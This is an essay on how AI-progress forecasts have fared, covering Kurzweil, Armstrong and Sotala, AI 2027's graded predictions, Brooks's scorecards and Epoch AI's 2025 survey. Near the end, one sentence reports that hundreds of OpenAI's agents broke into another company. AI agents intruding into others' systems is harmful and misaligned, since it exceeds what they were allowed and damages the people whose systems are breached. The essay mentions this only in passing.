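In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in a book in the late 1990s. He counted 115 of the 147 as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. The programmer Dan Luu traces the often-repeated figure of 86% to these numbers. Kurzweil had also graded a list of 108 predictions from the same book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", which together would be 94%.

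Other people graded Kurzweil's predictions much less generously than he did. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine independent assessors judged 42% of them true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and 12% undecided. A second group of volunteers found only 30% true and 57% false. The organiser had also marked some predictions himself and had given Kurzweil higher scores than either group, so he was probably not looking for a low score.

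Leniency about dates explains little of this gap. Kurzweil told Fortune that 78% of his predictions came true in exactly the right year, so counting near misses added only eight percentage points. The rest of the gap must come from disagreements about whether what he predicted happened at all.

Many of his predictions have several parts, and markers have to decide how to score a prediction when only some of its parts come true. Suppose each prediction has three parts, each with an independent 75% chance of being right. A marker who scores the parts separately will give 75%, while one who requires all three to be right will give 42%.

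Words such as "most" and "commonly" also make forecasts hard to grade. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software worked reasonably well by then, so a grader might pass him for predicting that the technology would exist, but would have to fail him on how people used it, because most of them typed.

The independent scores are more believable than Kurzweil's own, since he had a reputation to protect. But even 42% is hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the predictions were. Luu's survey of futurists gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because he made conservative predictions and bet against rash ones. That method is less safe with AI. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on at least five out of six of his exams before 2029, and two months later GPT-4 got an A on one of his exams.

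### Always fifteen to twenty-five years away

The best-known study of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which analysed 95 made since 1950. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed.

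The finding about non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible answers. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread this column as a list of experts, so Kurzweil, Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

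Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In this small sample, experts and non-experts differ, and the people working on AGI are the most optimistic. They may know more than the others, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

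The 15-to-25-year pattern doesn't depend on the faulty column, so it still holds. A sensible person could give the same answer every year, so the pattern doesn't prove that forecasters are making things up, as critics often claim. If you think human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, your median forecast is always twenty years away. But you should trust that 3.4% less if nothing happens for long enough. At that rate, there was only a one-in-eight chance of going sixty years without human-level AI. The people who said "twenty years" in 1960 were probably too optimistic, and anyone who says it now needs a reason that wasn't available then.

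### Marking AI 2027

Kokotajlo had a good record before he worked on *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly everything right. The exceptions it lists include American limits on chip exports and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came sooner than he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

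The AI 2027 scenario makes enough precise claims for people to grade it before the period it covers ends. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario, and its overall figure for 2025 was about 65%. Had that pace continued, real progress would have reached the scenario's January 2027 level in about December 2027, 32 months after the scenario was published instead of 21.

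Individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that one company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but the graders thought the real lead was two months at most.

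The total depended partly on the graders' choices. Nearly half the predictions were about computing power, so they averaged the category scores instead of the scores for each prediction. Averaging the predictions would have given 75%. The score for AI's time horizon on coding tasks was either 104% or 66%, depending on which version of their graph they graded, because the one they originally published contained an error.

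AI's effect on the speed of research got one of the lowest marks, 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. After the trial came out, the group decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. By its revised estimates, AI was helping only as much at the end of 2025 as the group had originally thought it was at the start.

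In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall mark to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the rise may come from the change in questions. They also admitted to several misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI. The last was their biggest error, though they suspect they picked a poor survey.

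In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is now speeding up AI research about five months earlier than in the scenario. A similar measure had scored 17% in February.

The group grades its own scenario, which is a weakness, but it has published its calculations, and the results were often unflattering. A more serious problem is that the scenario's most dramatic claims are about 2027, and getting 2025 roughly right was easier. The group acknowledged this when it wrote that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to know whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

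### Brooks's scorecard

Few sceptics have been as open to correction as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was his seventh review. The eighth, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), has a section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him.

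Brooks was pessimistic about most of these technologies when many companies were promising them soon. *The Overestimate* (thesythesis.ai, 2026) argues that he was still too optimistic, because society takes so long to reorganize around a new machine. He did correctly predict in 2018 that self-driving cars would take much longer than their makers claimed.

But many of his predictions only give a date before which something will not happen. For instance, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. That prediction can fail only if such a robot comes early, so it will be right whether the robot arrives in 2049 or never, and until 2048 each year without one adds to his apparent success. A proponent who predicts that something will happen by a certain year will be wrong if it happens late or never, so comparing the two sides' success rates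 is misleading.

His predictions about AI are harder to score than those about cars. He expected researchers to agree on the "next big thing" after deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Large language models became the next big thing at about the right time, but they are a kind of deep learning, so a strict scorer would say he was wrong.

Brooks retired his original tables in mid-2026 because few of the dates were left and many of the technologies had gone in directions nobody expected, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He will keep reviewing the same fields, along with five new predictions that run to January 2036. The new predictions are looser. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), he writes that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, but this doesn't predict whether the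 cars will succeed.

### Marcus's bets, and other near misses

Gary Marcus has made some checkable predictions. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. That seems to have been right. The bet is still open, and the proof task looks much easier than it did when he made the bet.

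He did worse at forecasting the industry's finances. In August 2024 he argued that the generative AI bubble might soon collapse. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $4.7 billion then to over $30 billion by the end of 2025. Companies with growing revenue can still be overvalued, so he may be right that there is a bubble, but it did not burst when he thought it might.

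Several proponents also made forecasts for 2025 that failed. Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. Less than eleven months after his deadline, a different company's model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The failure of McLau's forecast therefore didn't show that AI was far from contributing to such a proof.

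The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. With a year to go, both predictions look doubtful, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents have broken into another company and METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

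A test of forecasts is fairer when many people answer the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made such forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
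| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Some of that error came from the revenue figure in the survey, which was several months old, but most of it came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year. Only their forecasts for software faults and public concern were clearly too high.

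Panels less enthusiastic about AI have made larger errors in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast a median score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of very difficult programming problems, and the best system reached 33%. The test's problems change from time to time, so the two figures may not refer to the same set, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

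A detailed model can be wrong in the same way. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI could transform the economy, partly by predicting how quickly algorithms would improve. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at the rate she assumed and about 240 times as efficient at the real one. She based the 30% figure mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

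Zvi points out that METR's team was also surprised to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The direction of the errors depends on the subject. People have tended to expect human-level machines, self-driving cars and public alarm too early, while recent forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue have more often been too low. This fits Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists do. Revenue is an exception, because customers' spending suggests they already find the models useful.

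### Can a good score on benchmarks support a date?

Forecasts of AI scores can test people's predicted dates only if people with different dates would have predicted different scores. In Epoch AI's survey, the dates made surprisingly little difference. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts, but they were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

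People disagree about what benchmark scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades. They could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. A correct forecast of 41% on FrontierMath therefore doesn't support either timeline over the other. For the same reason, Kurzweil's success in forecasting computing prices supports his price curve much more than it supports his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

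Evidence about the disputed step is more useful. If AI systems start completing long research projects that nobody can easily check, Erdil should move his date earlier. If they keep doing well at mathematics but companies still can't trust them with a week of ordinary work, Lifland should move his date later.

Some forecasts can be tested soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction in checkable terms and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, still lists his forecast of AGI by 2027 as open.

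### How much should the false alarms count?

A rule for biased coins, which Yudkowsky borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a rough estimate of the chance that a forecaster's next forecast will be right. With no track record, that chance is 50%. After five misses and no hits, it is one in seven, or 14%, and after ten misses it is one in twelve. It keeps falling with each miss but never reaches zero, which seems about right for a forecaster who offers no evidence beyond confidence.

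The rule assumes that every forecast has the same chance of being right, but forecasts differ a great deal. Simon had programs that could prove simple theorems in logic, and he had to guess at everything between those programs and a human mind. Lifland and colleagues have measurements of AI doing part of the work they expect it to take over. They may be misreading those measurements, but Simon's failure is weak evidence that they are.

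The record would also look bad whether AGI were two years away or two hundred, because until machines can do everything people can, every forecast that they would do so by now must be wrong. The same was true of aeroplanes before one worked. In 1901, when every attempt to build one had failed, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew two years later.
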